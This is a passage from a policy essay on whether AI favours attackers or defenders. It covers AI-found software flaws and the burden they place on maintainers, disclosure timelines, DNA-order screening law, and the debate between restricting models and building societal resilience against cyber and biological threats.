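The main obstacle was people's time. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 possible flaws, of which people had checked about 6,000. Sending unchecked reports leaves the checking to maintainers. Poireault writes that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analysed, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

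AI can also write repairs, but they need checking too. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models of mid-2026 to repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every route of attack without also changing how the software behaved, though newer models may do better.

Organisations that control their own software and have staff to repair it are in a stronger position. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports almost 30 times as many issues fixed in Anthropic's own systems as open-source flaws patched. The two counts may cover problems of very different seriousness, but the contrast suggests that the same tool can protect a rich company well while mainly giving a volunteer more flaws to fix.

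Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will keep serious flaws private for at most 30 days and others for at most 45, down from 90 (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The old limit was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw soon, but different AI models increasingly find the same ones.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expected such overlap to favour defenders, because each fix is then more likely to remove a flaw that attackers also know. That benefit comes only once someone makes the fix. Until then, attackers have probably found the flaw too, so overlap also makes delay more dangerous. A shorter limit before disclosure pushes maintainers to work faster, but it also exposes users sooner if the fix isn't ready. Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

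The slow repairs had not led to a publicly known disaster by early autumn. Blanco, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6, more than a month after its release. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but the period is short, and outsiders rarely learn which model an attacker used. VulnCheck's count of exploited flaws still rose by about half over the year.

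### Why biology gives defenders less time

A software developer can send a fix to millions of computers at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to go through trials, and then people have to manufacture, transport and administer every dose. Britain authorised the first fully trialled COVID-19 vaccine in December 2020, an exceptionally fast eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

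A contagious disease keeps spreading while people prepare their response. If infections doubled every five days, starting the response 30 days late would mean 64 times as many infections. Most software attacks don't multiply this way, although some malicious programs spread by themselves.

Better AI may not help medical defenders as much as it helps attackers. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable protein model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone developed with a weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. One study is weak evidence for such a broad claim, and the advantage would help only attackers who could get past the other barriers.

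Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning helps show which defences are most promising. An attacker could get around a drug or vaccine for one disease by choosing another, just as an invader could go around a wall along one stretch of a border. Good masks protect against many airborne diseases, including unknown ones, and a government can buy them before anyone knows the threat. Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring, and drugs that work against many viruses. These defences depend mostly on factories and public budgets, so governments can start on them without waiting for better AI.

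### Checks on DNA orders

Some barriers to a biological attack don't depend on AI. Companies that make synthetic DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous agents and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whichever AI model the customer has used, so they remain useful after a capable model is widely available.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* similarly argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical material that is hard to get. Synthetic DNA is a much weaker bottleneck, since many laboratories order it for ordinary research, but it is still easier to control than information.

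The law on checking orders has been unsettled. In the United States, rules that grew out of President Biden's 2023 order on AI required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that check orders. The rules worked through research grants, so they placed no general duty on private buyers or sellers. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in May he told officials to revise or replace the rules within 90 days. Britain published voluntary guidance for companies in 2024. Amodei, who supports compulsory checks, wrote in January 2026 that they did not yet exist.

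Many companies check DNA orders voluntarily, but protection is only as good as the least careful supplier's checks. This is the strongest reason to require checks by law. The burden on honest customers should be modest if few orders need a closer look, though small laboratories and newcomers might wait longer for approval. Other defences are still needed, because checks cover only attempts that depend on ordering DNA.

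### Resilience or restriction first

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence today and want it to become central to managing AI's risks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. Kapoor and his co-authors expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so a society that relies on keeping these models from attackers will be unprotected when that fails. GLM-5.3 is evidence for this view. The three authors accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but not that preserving the status quo should be a goal in itself.

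Toner adds that long-term restriction would become steadily more intrusive. She imagines that building a nuclear weapon took less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin with a few large facilities and end up watching anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on a given AI ability would likewise reach more people as the computing power it required shrank.

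Others, such as Amodei, put restriction first because a single release of a pathogen could kill millions before anyone had a working defence. The biologist Kevin Esvelt also starts with restriction in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He would delay the spread of the means to cause pandemics, partly through checks on DNA orders, while governments built systems to detect any new pathogen and stocked protective equipment for essential workers.

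These positions are closer than their slogans suggest. Esvelt wants delay to make time for defences, and Toner favours modest delays for the same reason. They disagree mainly about how long restriction can last and whether governments will use the time. If a closed model's lead is five months and a national stockpile takes five years to build, restricting the model covers less than a tenth of the time needed. Even a long delay achieves little if nobody will build the stockpile until there is an emergency.

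Resilience suits fraud and routine hacking best, because defenders get quick feedback and can repair much of the damage. Restricting a general-purpose model to prevent these crimes would burden many honest users and probably stop few criminals for long. Resilience does less for the victims of fake sexual images. Companies can block requests for such images in the services they run, but not in models people have already downloaded.

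The case for restriction is strongest for detailed help with dangerous biology, where few people need the help, one successful attack could be catastrophic, and defences take years to build. Even then, work on masks, monitoring and vaccines should start at the same time, because the restriction may end before that work is done. For hospitals and power grids, a temporary restriction like the one on Mythos Preview makes sense if operators get money and staff to install repairs during the months it lasts. Otherwise, when the next open model arrives, they will know about more flaws but their equipment will be mostly unchanged.
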